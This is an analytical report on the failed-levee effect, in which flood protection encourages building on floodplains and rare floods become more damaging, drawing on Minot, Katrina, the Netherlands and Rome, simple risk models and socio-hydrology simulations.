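# Failed-levee effects: how protective safeguards can make failures rarer and worse

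## What the failed-levee effect is and where the name comes from

A levee is an embankment that keeps a river off the land beside it. Because the levee stops ordinary floods, people build on the land behind it, and a flood too large for the levee can then do more damage than it would have done if the levee had never been built. This is the failed-levee effect, and it can apply to any safeguard. Small failures become rarer, exposure (whatever could be lost) grows in response, and a failure too large for the safeguard does more harm than it would have done without the safeguard. Geographers who study floods described the pattern first. People now make similar arguments about safety equipment and artificial intelligence, but the quality of the evidence varies widely.

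Minot, North Dakota, lies on the Souris River. In 1983 a federal map marked the part of the town that a 1-in-100-year flood would cover, and building there was restricted. By 1995 engineers had finished improving an upstream dam and the town's levees, and the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) lifted the restrictions on about 98 percent of the area. The Minot Daily News told owners and developers to "go ahead and build". In June 2011 the river passed its 1881 record and overtopped the levees, and the town lost nearly $1 billion. In a preliminary analysis, Longenecker (2019, *Evaluating the Effects of Induced Development on Flood Hazards and Losses*) found that building after 1995 had raised the potential for damage.

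Minot's story fits the failed-levee effect, but the billion-dollar loss doesn't measure it. A record flood would have damaged the town even without levees, and many houses in its path were built before 1995. To measure the effect, we would have to compare the actual loss with what the same flood would have caused if the town had developed without levees, which we can't observe.

### The terms

The hazard is the damaging event itself, here a flood of a given size with a given chance of happening. Exposure is the people and property in its path. Vulnerability is the share of the exposed property that the flood destroys. If water reaches houses worth $100 million and ruins a quarter of their value, exposure is $100 million, vulnerability is one quarter and the loss is $25 million. (Disaster researchers often use "vulnerability" more broadly, for how well people can anticipate a disaster, cope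 with it and recover. The narrow sense keeps the arithmetic clean.)

The protection level is the severity up to which engineers design a safeguard to hold. For floods, they usually give it as a return period. *An interdisciplinary research agenda to explore the unintended consequences of structural flood protection* (Di Baldassarre, Kreibich and colleagues, 2018) gives the usual design range as 100 to 1,000 years in much of Europe, the United States and Australia, and 500 to 10,000 years in the Netherlands. The phrase "1 in 100 years" means a 1 percent chance in every year, though it misleads many people. A levee that holds exactly to that level has about a 15 percent chance of meeting a larger flood within 16 years, the interval at Minot, and about a 26 percent chance over a 30-year mortgage.

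The protection level is also an estimate, and sometimes an unreliable one. A simple method ranks the recorded floods by size and calculates each flood's return period as *T* = (*n* + 1)/*m*, where *n* is the number of years of records and *m* is the flood's rank. At Ames, Iowa, 37 years of records gave the largest flood a return period of 38/1, or 38 years. A larger flood in 1993 made that flood the second largest in 38 years, which cut its return period to 39/2, or 19.5 years. Longenecker recounts that the 1993 flood also raised the estimated 100-year flow at Ames by roughly a third, from 10,200 to 13,500 cubic feet per second. A levee designed for the earlier figure would no longer have provided its nominal level of protection, even though the levee itself had not changed.

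Residual risk is the risk that remains once a safeguard is in place. For a levee, it comes from floods that exceed the design and from breaks under floods the levee was designed to hold.

### Four conditions

A failed-levee effect, in the sense used here, requires all of the following:

1. The safeguard makes small failures rarer.
2. Exposure grows, or people let their precautions lapse.
3. The safeguard causes that change.
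4. A failure beyond the safeguard does more harm than the same event would have done had the safeguard never existed.

Safeguards are meant to make small failures rarer, and most levees do. Growth in exposure is also easy to observe. Lapsed precautions are harder to measure because they depend on what people believe and what the rules require. In four flood-prone communities in northeastern Italy, researchers asked residents to rate statements about the local protection works from 1 (strong disagreement) to 5 (strong agreement). On average, residents gave 4.49 to the statement that the works make villagers feel safe and 3.92 to the statement that they eliminate the possibility of serious damage. Yet Di Baldassarre and colleagues, who report these figures, also cite studies in Germany and France in which households in protected areas took more precautions than households in unprotected ones.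 German households in protected areas were also more likely to have flood insurance, because of how the German insurance system works. Complacency behind levees is therefore common enough to be a concern, but it varies too much to be taken for granted.

In the United States, a regulation causes some of the effect that people usually attribute to psychology. Once FEMA accredits a levee against the 1-in-100-year flood, its maps place the land behind the levee outside the zone where federal rules require flood insurance. Estimates collected by Longenecker put compliance with the requirement at about 75 to 80 percent inside the zone, while only about 20 percent of homeowners outside it buy a policy. A lapsed policy lowers the owner's chance of rebuilding after a flood but does not change the physical damage.

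Most of the argument is about causation. Towns grow for reasons unrelated to levees, and a town that has already grown is more likely to demand one, in which case the growth leads to the levee. Di Baldassarre and colleagues draw a useful distinction between how much a region builds, which depends on social and economic trends, and where it builds, which flood protection shifts towards the river. On this account, the levee is responsible for the shift but not for all of the growth.

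The growth satisfies the condition whether or not anyone planned it. A report for the US Congress called it ironic that protection attracts development. Longenecker disagrees, because federal benefit-cost rules count future development among the benefits that justify a levee. The growth may also be worth having, because floodplains are often good places for trade and jobs.

A safeguard can meet all four conditions of the definition and still reduce average losses. Suppose a town without a levee has a flood that costs $10 million once in ten years and one that costs $50 million once in a hundred years. Its average loss is $1.5 million a year. A levee then stops the smaller flood completely, and people double what they have built on the floodplain. The large flood now costs $100 million, but the average loss falls to $1 million a year. It would exceed its old value only if people more than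 tripled what they had built. Evidence that the worst flood is now worse is therefore not evidence that floods now cost more on average, though writers on levees fairly often move from the first claim to the second.

### From White to Burby

In 1891 the geologist W. J. McGee complained that people settle in the path of floods. Gilbert White, a geographer at the University of Chicago, cited him in *Human Adjustment to Floods* (1945), the dissertation that became the founding text of the subject. White argued that American policymakers considered only whether engineers should protect a floodplain, and neglected the alternatives of moving goods before a flood arrived, altering buildings, and using the land differently. "Floods are 'acts of God,' but flood losses are largely acts of man", he wrote. In his account, federal protection lowered the hazard for people already on a floodplain but also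 drew new occupants onto land that might otherwise have stayed empty or nearly so.

White's text supports the effect less clearly than its reputation suggests. A pamphlet from the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers credits him with showing that flood works can increase damage when unsuspecting people develop land "supposedly protected", which is a fair reading of his remarks on new occupants. But White also thought that levees apparently caused no major changes in urban land use, which comes close to denying the effect in cities, where later writers have most often looked for it. He also listed the citizens of New Orleans, going about their business behind a levee with the river high above the streets, among his examples of wise adjustment to floods.

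The phrase "levee effect" originally referred to farmers moving their crops over the levee onto the unprotected strip beside the river once they had filled the protected land. Ian Burton used it this way in a 1962 dissertation on farming in floodplains. Longenecker, who traces the usage, treats this as one of several definitions in circulation.

The modern sense comes mostly from the Midwestern floods of 1993, when about 70 percent of the levees in the upper Midwest failed. In *The Levee Love Affair*, Tobin (1995) wrote of the nation's "undying affair with levees". He granted that levees are cheap, easy to build and in many respects effective, but worried that they give people a false sense of security. People then stop preparing for floods and start building, so when a levee fails, the losses can exceed those of a town that never had one. He also held that when a flood overtops a levee,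 the design has not strictly failed, because every design has a limit that a river will eventually exceed.

Tobin wrote that levees could worsen losses "under certain circumstances", and that nobody had yet made a comprehensive study. Pielke's *Nine Fallacies of Floods* (1999) repeated both the definition and the caveat, and distinguished two ways levees can increase losses. They can make people complacent and so less prepared, and they can encourage building where floods can reach. In the terms above, complacency raises vulnerability and building raises exposure.

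After Hurricane Katrina flooded most of New Orleans in 2005, Burby (2006), in *Hurricane Katrina and the Paradoxes of Government Disaster Policy*, gave the idea a broader name, the safe development paradox. He argued that the federal government had substantially increased the potential for catastrophic losses by trying to make hazardous areas safer. He paired this with a "local government paradox", in which local officials pay too little attention to limiting vulnerability although their own citizens suffer most in a disaster. Kates, Colten and colleagues (2007), in *Reconstruction of New Orleans after Hurricane Katrina*, proposed a more general pattern, which they trace to 1979 work on climate fluctuations. Over the long run, societies reduce the harm from fairly frequent events, with return periods of up to about 100 years, but in doing so may become more vulnerable to rarer ones.

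Other names for the effect have since appeared, including "safety dilemma" and "levee paradox", and they all describe much the same thing. *Flood levee influences on community preparedness* (Gissing, Van Leeuwen and colleagues, 2018) investigated the levee paradox in the Australian town of Lismore.

Collenteur, Moel and colleagues (2015) used the phrase "failed-levee effect" in *The failed-levee effect*, alongside the question of whether societies learn from flood disasters. Many researchers had studied how human activity changes flood risk, but few had asked how a flood changes settlement afterwards. Collenteur, Moel and colleagues examined this and found a mixed answer. In *Debates—Perspectives on socio-hydrology*, Di Baldassarre, Viglione and colleagues (2015) distinguish adaptation, meaning the warning systems and planning changes that often follow a flood, from the levee effect, which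 sets in when frequent floods stop. This distinction helps to place Collenteur's work, which concerns what happens after a flood.

This report therefore extends the phrase "failed-levee effect" to the whole sequence of protection, growth and larger loss, and to safeguards that have nothing to do with water. "Levee effect" keeps its usual meaning, the growth of people and property behind a levee because the levee is there. That growth can continue for a century without a failure. There is then a levee effect but, so far, only the potential for a failed-levee effect.

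### Related ideas

Risk compensation means taking more risk because one is better protected, as when a cyclist puts on a helmet and rides faster. It often causes a failed-levee effect, but either can occur without the other. The faster cyclist may have more crashes of every size, whereas the extra harm behind a levee occurs when a flood is too large for the levee to hold. Risk compensation also suggests that people notice the protection and trade some of it for speed or convenience. Some residents behind levees do this, but others mistakenly believe that floods are over.

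Economists measure compensation by the offset, the fraction of a safeguard's expected benefit that changed behaviour cancels. In the invented town above, the levee alone would have cut the average loss by $1 million a year. Doubling the property on the floodplain cancels half of that reduction, an offset of 50 percent, and tripling it cancels the whole reduction, an offset of 100 percent.

Risk homeostasis predicts complete offset. Wilde (1982) argues in *The Theory of Risk Homeostasis* that a population's accident rate ultimately depends on one factor, the level of risk its members aim for. According to the theory, if roads are made safer, drivers will adjust until the accident rate returns to that target, so a lasting improvement requires changing the target itself. The theory has attracted both experimental support and fierce criticism. A failed-levee effect doesn't require complete offset,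 so it could still occur if risk homeostasis were refuted. In the invented town, the large flood cost twice as much as before at an offset of 50 percent, and a smaller offset would still have made it worse.

In moral hazard, someone else bears the loss. White already thought that public relief had become so widespread that floods had lost much of their menace. A UC Davis article on levees gives a later example from Natomas, near Sacramento, where a levee was built around largely undeveloped floodplain and billions of dollars of building followed. Developers and the local tax base gained, while residents, the state and US taxpayers took on the residual risk. A developer can fully understand the danger and still build. The remedy for moral hazard is to make the person who decides carry the loss, but that would do little for a family that puts its own savings into a house because it believes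 the river can no longer reach it. Both kinds of decision can occur behind the same levee, which is one reason it is hard to infer motive from counts of new houses.

The preparedness paradox concerns how people judge a danger after they have averted it. Programmers repaired computers before the year 2000, little went wrong, and many people concluded that the repairs had been unnecessary. The usual fear is that people who reason this way will stop paying for prevention. A town that cuts its levee-maintenance budget after thirty dry years is an example of the paradox, even if nobody has built a new house. In a failed-levee effect, by contrast, the levee may be in perfect repair when the river overflows it.

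### Wildfire

Forest fires are the hardest case for the definition. When fire crews put out small fires quickly, dead wood and undergrowth accumulate, and a fire that escapes them has more to burn. The result looks like the levee effect, since small fires become rarer but an escaped fire does more harm than it would have in a forest that had burned occasionally. Kates and colleagues present this alongside the levee effect as another way that reducing frequent losses can raise the potential for catastrophe.

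The step in between is different, because the fuel builds up whether or not anyone moves into the woods, buys a more expensive house or stops clearing the gutters. The hazard can grow while exposure and vulnerability stay the same. Under the four conditions, then, suppression that only builds up fuel is closely related to the failed-levee effect but is not an instance of it.

Levees can work in this way too. White described how neighbouring districts along the Illinois and Yazoo rivers built levees against each other, narrowing the channel until flood crests rose several feet higher than the engineers had expected. Longenecker cites hydrologists who wrote in 1977 that water from a failed levee spills onto the floodplain at a much higher level than it would have reached without a levee system. Part of the extra damage behind a real levee may therefore come from hydraulics rather than from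 changes in people's behaviour.

The distinction matters most when choosing a remedy. Zoning, warnings and insurance rules influence people's decisions but leave the dead wood on the forest floor. Thinning the forest or burning it deliberately removes the fuel, but does nothing about a suburb that has spread into the trees because nobody there remembers a fire. A place can easily have both problems, and nobody can tell from the size of the loss in one bad fire how much each contributed.

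## Models of when protection raises the expected loss

The invented town from the previous section could triple its property before its average flood loss returned to the old level. The amount of growth needed to cancel a levee's benefit depends on how much of the old damage came from floods that the levee can stop.

### The arithmetic of a levee

Suppose a floodplain holds property worth 100 units. Each year there is a 9 percent chance of a moderate flood, which destroys 10 units, and a 1 percent chance of a severe flood, which destroys 50. The expected, or average, loss is 0.09 × 10 + 0.01 × 50, or 1.4 units a year. A levee that stops the moderate flood but not the severe one reduces the expected loss to 0.5 units a year.

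People then build behind the levee. If the new property is as easy to damage as the old, losses grow in proportion to the total amount of property, and the levee's benefit is gone once property has grown by a factor of 1.4/0.5, or 2.8.

The same calculation works for any levee. The break-even factor is one plus the ratio of the average loss the levee prevents to the average loss it leaves. If a levee prevents nine-tenths of the average loss, the town behind it can grow tenfold before its average loss returns to the original level. If the levee prevents only a third, the town reaches that level after growing by half. But the loss in a severe flood rises as soon as the town starts to grow.

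These calculations slightly overstate the levee's benefit. If residents who feel safe stop moving their belongings upstairs, a severe flood might destroy 70 percent of the property instead of 50. The expected loss with the levee then rises from 0.5 to 0.7, and the break-even factor falls to 2. If instead the levee breaks in one out of ten moderate floods, the expected loss rises from 0.5 to 0.59, and the break-even factor falls to about 2.4.

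These figures are also totals, which don't show the effect on individual owners. Each 100 units of property behind the levee loses 0.5 a year on average, however much is built around it, so every owner is safer than before, even in a town that has grown past break-even. Whether the extra losses count against the levee depends on where the newcomers would otherwise have lived. If they would have lived on high ground, all their flood losses are new. If they would have lived on an unprotected floodplain with the same floods, they would have lost 1.4 per 100 a year there, so moving behind the levee cuts their losses by almost two-thirds. In that case, the region's losses can fall even though the town's rise.

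Living by a river also has benefits. Suppose a riverside location is worth 2 units a year more for every 100 units of property than a location that doesn't flood. The table includes this benefit in the calculations above but leaves out the cost of the levee.

| Situation | Expected loss per year | Loss in a severe flood | Value of the location per year | Value minus expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
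| No levee | 1.4 | 50 | 2.0 | 0.6 |
| Levee, no growth | 0.5 | 50 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Levee, property doubled | 1.0 | 100 | 4.0 | 3.0 |
| Levee, property × 2.8 | 1.4 | 140 | 5.6 | 4.2 |
| Levee, property × 4 | 2.0 | 200 | 8.0 | 6.0 |

In the last row, the average loss is higher than without a levee, and the severe flood does four times as much damage. The town is still far better off, and would be even if it paid 2 units a year for the levee.

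This favorable result depends on how much newcomers gain from the location. Owners who pay for their own flood damage will build only where the advantage exceeds the expected loss, which is 1.4 per 100 before the levee and 0.5 after it. The levee therefore makes building worthwhile where the advantage is between 0.5 and 1.4 per 100. If somebody else covers the damage, owners will build for any advantage, however small. Suppose 300 units of new property gain only 0.1 per 100 from the location. They add 0.3 a year in value and 1.5 in expected losses, so the town's net gain drops from 1.5 to 0.3, below the 0.6 it had with no levee.

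Averaging also makes a loss of 200 once a century equal to a loss of 2 every year. Few governments or insurers would accept that, because they would have to find the 200 all at once. Conditional value at risk, the average loss over a stated worst fraction of outcomes, is one way to measure this concern. For the worst 1 percent of years, it rises from 50 in the first row to 200 in the last, while the expected loss rises only from 1.4 to 2.0.

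### Choosing how much risk to take

So far the growth factor has been chosen to suit each example. A model of choice instead derives it from what people want. The best-known use of this reasoning is the economist Sam Peltzman's 1975 work on how drivers respond to safer cars, but the reasoning requires no data and very little mathematics.

Let an agent choose a level of activity *c*, such as how fast to drive. If nothing goes wrong, it gains *c*. If there is an accident, it gets nothing. The chance of an accident is *c*/*S*, where *S* stands for safety, so more activity is more dangerous and more safety makes any given activity less so. The agent's expected payoff is

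*c*(1 − *c*/*S*) = *c* − *c*²/*S*.

A small increase in activity changes this by 1 − 2*c*/*S* per unit, which is zero at *c* = *S*/2. The agent does best at that level, where the probability of an accident is one half for any value of *S*.

With *S* = 10, the agent picks 5 and expects a payoff of 2.5. If safety doubles to 20 and the agent stays at 5, its accident probability falls to one quarter and its expected payoff rises to 3.75. But it can do better by moving to 10, which returns the accident probability to one half and raises the expected payoff to 5. This move offsets 100 percent of the reduction in accident probability, and the expected loss doubles because the agent now loses 10 instead of 5 in an accident.

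The figure of one half depends on the formula used for the chance of an accident. If that chance is *c*²/*S*, for instance, it stays at one third. The offset is complete because extra safety lets the agent scale up its activity at an unchanged risk, and the agent uses all of the extra safety to do so.

Whether the offset is partial, full or more than full depends on how the agent values doing nothing. So far, doing nothing and having an accident were both worth zero, which is implausible for driving. If doing nothing is instead worth *k* and an accident is still worth zero, the payoff becomes (*c* + *k*)(1 − *c*/*S*), the best choice becomes (*S* − *k*)/2, and the accident probability becomes 1/2 − *k*/(2*S*).

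| Safety *S* | Accident probability if abstaining is worse than an accident (*k* = −10) | If they are equally bad (*k* = 0) | If abstaining is better (*k* = 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 75% | 50% | 25% |
| 40 | 62.5% | 50% | 37.5% |
| 100 | 55% | 50% | 45% |

Safety makes accidents rarer only in the column for *k* = −10, and even there the agent offsets much of the benefit. This column describes someone so desperate that failure would leave them no worse off, such as a dying patient choosing the dose of a dangerous drug. In the ordinary case, where staying at home is better than a crash, more safety leads to more accidents. For example, when *k* is 10 and *S* is 10 or less, the activity is so dangerous that the agent abstains and there are no accidents. The agent takes part only when the activity is safer, and accidents then become possible.

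Safety engineering can still reduce accidents because most activities stop being worth expanding at some point, even without danger. If *k* stays at 10 and activity above 15 brings no further gain, the accident probability climbs to 37.5 percent at *S* = 40, where activity reaches 15. Beyond that point the agent has no reason to increase activity, so more safety lowers the accident probability, which falls to 10 percent at *S* = 150.

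Aviation seems to have followed this curve. Hardly anyone would board an aircraft as unreliable as the earliest ones, so the first improvements helped to create the traffic in which people died. An airline today would gain very little from flying less carefully, and better equipment mostly prevents crashes. Protection is therefore likely to raise the expected loss only where people would rather abstain than have an accident, and fear of accidents keeps their activity well below the level they would otherwise choose. Adding protection makes good sense where people already take as much of the risk as they want.

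The effect of protection also depends on the type of danger. Suppose a second hazard strikes with a probability of 20 percent no matter what the agent does. With *k* = 0, the agent still picks *S*/2, and its total chance of an accident is 60 percent. Removing the second hazard lowers this to 50 percent and gives the agent no reason to change its behaviour, so nothing offsets the gain in safety. Protection encourages more activity when it helps agents who take more risk more than it helps cautious ones.

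All this assumes that the agent knows how safe it is. An agent that always believes *S* to be 50% higher than it is will have an accident three times out of four at every level of safety, so its error doesn't make the offset worse. Overestimating an improvement can. If safety rises from 10 to 20 and the agent (with *k* = 0 again) thinks it has risen to 30, it moves from 5 to 15, and its accident probability rises from one half to three quarters. If it doesn't notice the improvement, it stays at 5 and has half as many accidents as before. Safeguards are therefore more likely to backfire when people overrate them than when people don't know about them.

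More safety can't hurt an agent that understands it, because the agent could always behave as before. But if each accident injures other people in proportion to *c*, those injuries grow with *S* even as the agent gains. The model therefore supports objections to safeguards when people misjudge the protection or when others bear part of the loss.

These models are harder to test because people usually adjust to protection after it arrives, and accidents fall in the meantime. A study that ends too soon will find a benefit that later shrinks. Drivers might adjust over months or years, while a floodplain can take decades to fill with buildings.

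Levees fit the model only roughly. Driving faster makes a crash more likely, whereas a new house adds to the loss from a flood without making the flood more likely. The agent in the model also makes a single choice knowing the facts, while a town grows over generations, as the people who remember the last flood die or move away.

### Towns that forget

Hydrologists have tried to capture this slower process in models where a settlement, its levees and its memory of floods all change together. They call the field socio-hydrology. The most widely reused model is one that Di Baldassarre and colleagues published in 2015. It follows a town on a floodplain through a series of high waters, and it starts from the share of the town that each one destroys:

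*F* = 1 − exp(−(*W* + *ξH*)/*α*) if *W* + *ξH* is greater than *H*, and *F* = 0 otherwise.

Here *W* is the height the water would reach without the levee, and *H* is the height of the levee. The levee raises the water by *ξH*, with *ξ* set at 0.2, so a 5-metre levee holds back only floods that would otherwise have reached 4 metres or less. The constant *α*, set at 10 metres, controls how quickly damage rises with depth.

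Between floods, the density of settlement *D*, which runs from 0 to 1, changes at the rate *ρ*(1 − *D*(1 + *aM*)), where *M* is the town's memory of flooding. With no memory, people gradually fill the floodplain. With *a* = 5, the density moves towards one half when *M* is 0.2. Memory fades at 6 percent a year and halves in about twelve years.

When a flood hits, the town loses *F* × *D*, and its density drops and its memory rises by that amount. If the town is a "green" society, it never builds levees and only thins out its settlement. A "technological" society also raises its levee by 1.1 times the height the water reached above it.

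Di Baldassarre and colleagues ran both societies through the same sequence of gradually worsening floods. The green society had frequent losses, but never more than about 25 percent. Between 1950 and 1980, floods of similar size did it less and less damage, because each one renewed the town's memory of flooding and slowed building. The technological society lost nothing from 1955 to 2045, but in 2048 an exceptional flood came over the levee and destroyed around 70 percent.

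In the equations, nearly all of the difference in losses comes from how many people live in the floodplain. At the published rate of forgetting, a town retains less than half a percent of its initial memory of flooding after ninety dry years, and by then people have almost filled the floodplain. For a natural flood of 10 metres and a levee of 8 metres, the formula gives similar damage shares, 69 percent with the levee and 63 percent without it. But a full floodplain loses the whole 69 percent, while an unprotected town that has kept its density down to 0.3 loses about 19 percent.

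Much of this result therefore follows from the model's assumptions. Once water passes the top of the levee, the damage depends on the water's full height, as if there were no levee. Only the memory of past losses restrains building, so a levee that prevents losses must lead the town to forget the risk. The model leaves out flood maps, zoning rules and insurance premiums. There is some support for giving experience such a large role. In a survey of 400 residents of flood-prone areas that the modellers cite, 90 percent named past flooding as the main source of their awareness and 5 percent mentioned official information. But being aware of flooding is very different from deciding where to build.

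Di Baldassarre and colleagues varied the model's parameters and also tried an older version of the model. Technological societies remained prone to rare catastrophes throughout, so the result doesn't depend on one choice of parameters. Faster forgetting made losses larger, and a technological society with a long memory coped better. These checks can't show that the structure shared by both versions is right, because in both, building depends on memory and memory depends on floods.

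The 25 and 70 percent figures also describe single floods, so they don't show which society lost more in total. *Exploring the role of risk perception in influencing flood losses over time* (Ridolfi, Albrecht and Di Baldassarre, 2020) comes closer to answering that by adding up the losses of four imaginary societies. One ignored flood risk, one played it down, one built levees on expert advice, and one relied on public participation and kept people away from the river. The levee builders lost much less in total than the two careless societies, and not substantially more than the participatory one. As in the earlier simulations, they also settled densely and suffered an occasional disaster. In this model, levees made the worst flood worse but still reduced the total loss compared with doing little or nothing.

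Ridolfi and colleagues go further and conclude that raising awareness works better than building levees. Their parameter settings make that conclusion hard to avoid. They gave the participatory society the highest preparedness, the longest memory and a floodplain growth rate of 0.1 to 1 percent a year, against 2 to 4 percent for the levee builders. Slow growth keeps flood losses low because few people live where floods strike. They also did not test a society that builds levees and keeps its people alert, which is what many flood agencies would say they aim for.

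### When growth counts as a benefit

These simulations treat density only as a source of potential losses. An earlier model also included the economic benefit of living near water. Di Baldassarre, Viglione and colleagues (2013), in *Socio-hydrology*, simulated an invented village called WetTown over 2,000 years. Its wealth could grow by up to 2 percent a year at the riverbank, and this growth declined with distance, reaching zero 5 kilometres away. Floods destroyed part of that wealth and frightened people into moving away. After a flood, WetTown raised its levee if the damage had exceeded the cost of the work and it could still afford to pay.

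The model runs differed only in the price of levees. WetTown built levees after its first flood when they were cheap, and could never build them when they were very expensive. At a middling price, it went about 700 years before building any. People then moved closer to the river, and some floods disappeared while others became more destructive. This run is the closest of the set to a controlled experiment, since the same town faced the same river before and after it started building levees.

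Whether the levees were good for WetTown depended on how well they lasted. When levees lost about half their height in 200 years, the town with cheap levees grew the least, because floods kept setting it back. When they lost about 5 percent over the same period, it grew the most, with fewer but more intense floods. The town had the worst disasters in both cases, and only the assumption about upkeep differed. The bottom row of the earlier table shows the same result, reached in a different way.

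A single simulation of one river can also mislead, because the result depends so much on when the big floods arrive. Viglione, Di Baldassarre and colleagues (2014), in *Insights from socio-hydrology modelling on dealing with flood risk*, simulated the same town under 1,000 random flood histories for each combination of three attitudes: how long people remember floods, how willing they are to live with the danger, and how much a newly raised levee reassures them.

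Floods destroyed towns whose residents forgot quickly and took risks freely, because they settled on the riverbank. Towns whose residents never forgot floods and didn't trust their levees moved so far from the river that their economies withered. Most of the towns that prospered were between these extremes. Towns with levees needed a longer memory than those without, presumably because levees made floods, and so reminders of the danger, less frequent. High trust in levees held a town back only when its residents had short memories and a high appetite for risk, and it rescued some fearful towns that would otherwise have abandoned good land.

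For some combinations of attitudes and flood statistics, the town grew steadily in one history and collapsed in another. In one collapse, long quiet spells came while the town was still small, and people moved too close to the water. An expected loss calculated from flood probabilities alone would miss this because it ignores the order in which floods arrive. Real cases also call for caution, since a levee town that was ruined and one that flourished might have differed only in luck.

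### Households that decide for themselves

All these models treat the town as a single decision-maker, whereas agent-based models simulate many separate decision-makers and add up the results. Haer, Husby and colleagues (2020) built an agent-based model of the European Union in *The safe development paradox*, using flood maps for events from the 5-year to the 1,000-year flood. Regional governments in the model raise dikes when a cost-benefit calculation favours it. Some do this calculation only after a flood, and others do it every six years. Households decide whether to flood-proof existing homes, which is assumed to prevent 85 percent of the damage, and whether to raise new ones by a metre.

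Some of the simulated households judge the danger correctly. The others overestimate it just after a flood and then lose interest, as a memory term shrinks by more than a third in each year without a flood. Memory fades far more slowly in the 2015 model of towns, where its half-life is twelve years. The difference suggests that evidence constrains these numbers only loosely.

Haer and colleagues describe how governments that plan ahead can reduce expected annual damage, averaged over all floods, while increasing the damage a flood of a given size would do, as people move in behind the dikes and households stop protecting their own homes. Damage from extreme floods rose considerably under high protection, especially in large cities. Policies that encouraged flood-proofing could largely cancel this increase.

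A levee can raise the expected loss even if nobody moves in and nobody makes a mistake, because it can lead households to give up flood-proofing. In the first example, 100 units of property have an expected loss of 1.4 a year. Flood-proofing that prevents 85 percent of the damage saves 1.19 a year, so it is worth buying at a price of 0.8 a year. Once a levee stops the moderate flood, flood-proofing saves only 0.425 a year, which is less than its price, so a sensible household stops paying for it. The household's expected loss then rises from 0.21 to 0.5 a year, and the damage from a severe flood rises from 7.5 to 50. The household is still better off, because its combined annual cost of damage and flood-proofing falls from 1.01 to 0.5 (plus its share of the levee's cost).

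### How far records support the models

Di Baldassarre and colleagues called their first model an "educated hypothesis" and warned against using it to predict what will happen in a particular place. They argued that fitting such a model to one site proves little, because anyone can do it with enough parameters, and that a better test is whether it reproduces patterns seen around the world, such as the levee effect. This argument is reasonable up to a point, but they had chosen the equations with those patterns in mind. Reproducing the patterns therefore shows that the explanation is coherent, but not that it is correct.

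*Human-flood interactions in Rome over the past 150 years* (Di Baldassarre, Saccà and colleagues, 2017) makes the most direct comparison with records. The Tiber flooded Rome disastrously in December 1870, a month before the city became the capital of Italy. The government then built high walls along the river, and the population of the floodplain districts grew. When run with the historical water levels, the 2015 model produced a similar rise in population density over the twentieth century, with memory of flooding fading as the walls kept the river out.

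The match is weaker evidence than it looks. The researchers set the parameters by expert judgement, and several differ greatly from those in the original paper. The growth rate, for example, is a tenth of its earlier value. To convert population into density, they had to guess how many people the floodplain could hold, which they put at between one and two million. A new national capital would also have attracted people even without river walls. Growth near the Tiber slowed in recent decades because people moved to the suburbs, a shift the model leaves out.

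Memory, on which the explanation rests, was the hardest quantity to check. The researchers asked residents about recent high waters that had stayed within the walls. Of those who answered, 82 percent remembered the one in 2014 and 9 percent the one in 1986. Di Baldassarre and colleagues derived a memory half-life of about 2.5 years from the survey, compared with the 11.5 years they had assumed in the model. They considered the two compatible because people should forget a near miss sooner than a real flood. The two percentages alone imply a half-life closer to nine years, and some of the people who couldn't remember 1986 may not have been born by then. Both survey estimates are based on near misses, so they are weak evidence of how long residents remember a catastrophe.

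Di Baldassarre and colleagues say they did not intend the comparison as a validation, and it could not have been a full one. The walls have kept major floods out of Rome for many decades, so the records can be used to check what the model implies about growth, but they include no flood over the walls against which to check the loss.

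## Settlement behind levees: what the records show

Researchers can count the houses behind a levee in any year, but they can compare losses only after a large flood. They can never observe the expected loss directly, because it depends mostly on floods that haven't happened yet. Most studies therefore measure growth in exposure, which alone doesn't prove that either the worst loss or the expected loss has increased.

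### What counts as evidence

In *When risk reduction backfires*, Fusinato, Kobiyama and Madruga de Brito (2026) reviewed 56 case studies of the levee effect and the safe development paradox, published between 2001 and November 2025. They judged that 39 of the studies gave conclusive evidence of the effect. Only three reported that it was absent or had been limited, for example by residents who prepared for floods anyway.

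This is less impressive than it sounds, because the reviewers accepted any of three kinds of evidence: more building in protected areas, weaker preparation or a false feeling of safety, and more damage from rare floods. A study can therefore count as conclusive without any figures on flood damage, and none of the three kinds is enough to show a higher expected loss. Of the 56 studies, 24 looked at exposure alone. This has become more common, rising from about a third of the older papers to 11 of the 16 (68.8 percent) from 2024 and 2025.

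Fusinato and colleagues object that population growth in a protected area can't confirm the effect by itself, because it doesn't measure how well people cope. They are right about losses, which depend on vulnerability as well as exposure. A researcher who wants to show only that a levee draws people in can do without figures on preparedness, but still needs evidence beyond the growth itself that the levee caused it.

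Researchers probably choose places where a town has visibly grown behind its levee, since there is little to write about a town that stayed the same size. A count of 39 in 56 therefore doesn't mean that seven levees in ten attract settlement.

### More people near the river

The urban area exposed to flooding in the Netherlands grew sixfold during the 20th century, according to a 2011 land-use analysis by De Moel and colleagues, cited by Di Baldassarre and colleagues. Dutch towns grew on high ground too, so the share of all urban land that lies in flood-prone areas is a better measure of the effect of protection. That share fell substantially after the catastrophic flood of 1953, then rose from about 27 to about 31 percent as engineers built new defences, including the Delta Works. Had it stayed at 27 percent, the flood-prone urban area would have ended up about an eighth smaller. The shift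 towards protected land therefore explains only a small part of the sixfold growth, and jobs near the coast may explain some of that shift.

Worldwide, people seem to prefer land that rarely floods over land that often does. In *Flood hazard potential reveals global floodplain settlement patterns*, Devitt, Neal and colleagues (2023) combined a flood model with population maps for 1.2 million stretches of river. They found that about 2 billion people live on land that a 1-in-1,000-year flood would cover, 1.4 billion of them on land that a 1-in-100-year flood would also cover. On the most common type of floodplain, a flat valley bottom that ends at a slope, population is denser in rarely flooded zones than in frequently flooded ones in every country except East Timor. On deltas and similar wide, flat land in China, India, Bangladesh and Vietnam, more than 160 million people live in zones that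 flood only in rare, extreme events.

This pattern makes the levee effect plausible, because a levee turns frequently flooded land into rarely flooded land, but it isn't a test of the effect. Devitt and colleagues looked at where people live at one point in time, without comparing the same places before and after anyone built defences. Much of the land that seldom floods is also simply a sensible place to live. In many European and Asian countries, more people in total live in the frequently flooded zones, because those zones are much larger. Some of these countries have high standards of protection, but others appear to have very little, and people there may farm the wet land or have nowhere else to go.

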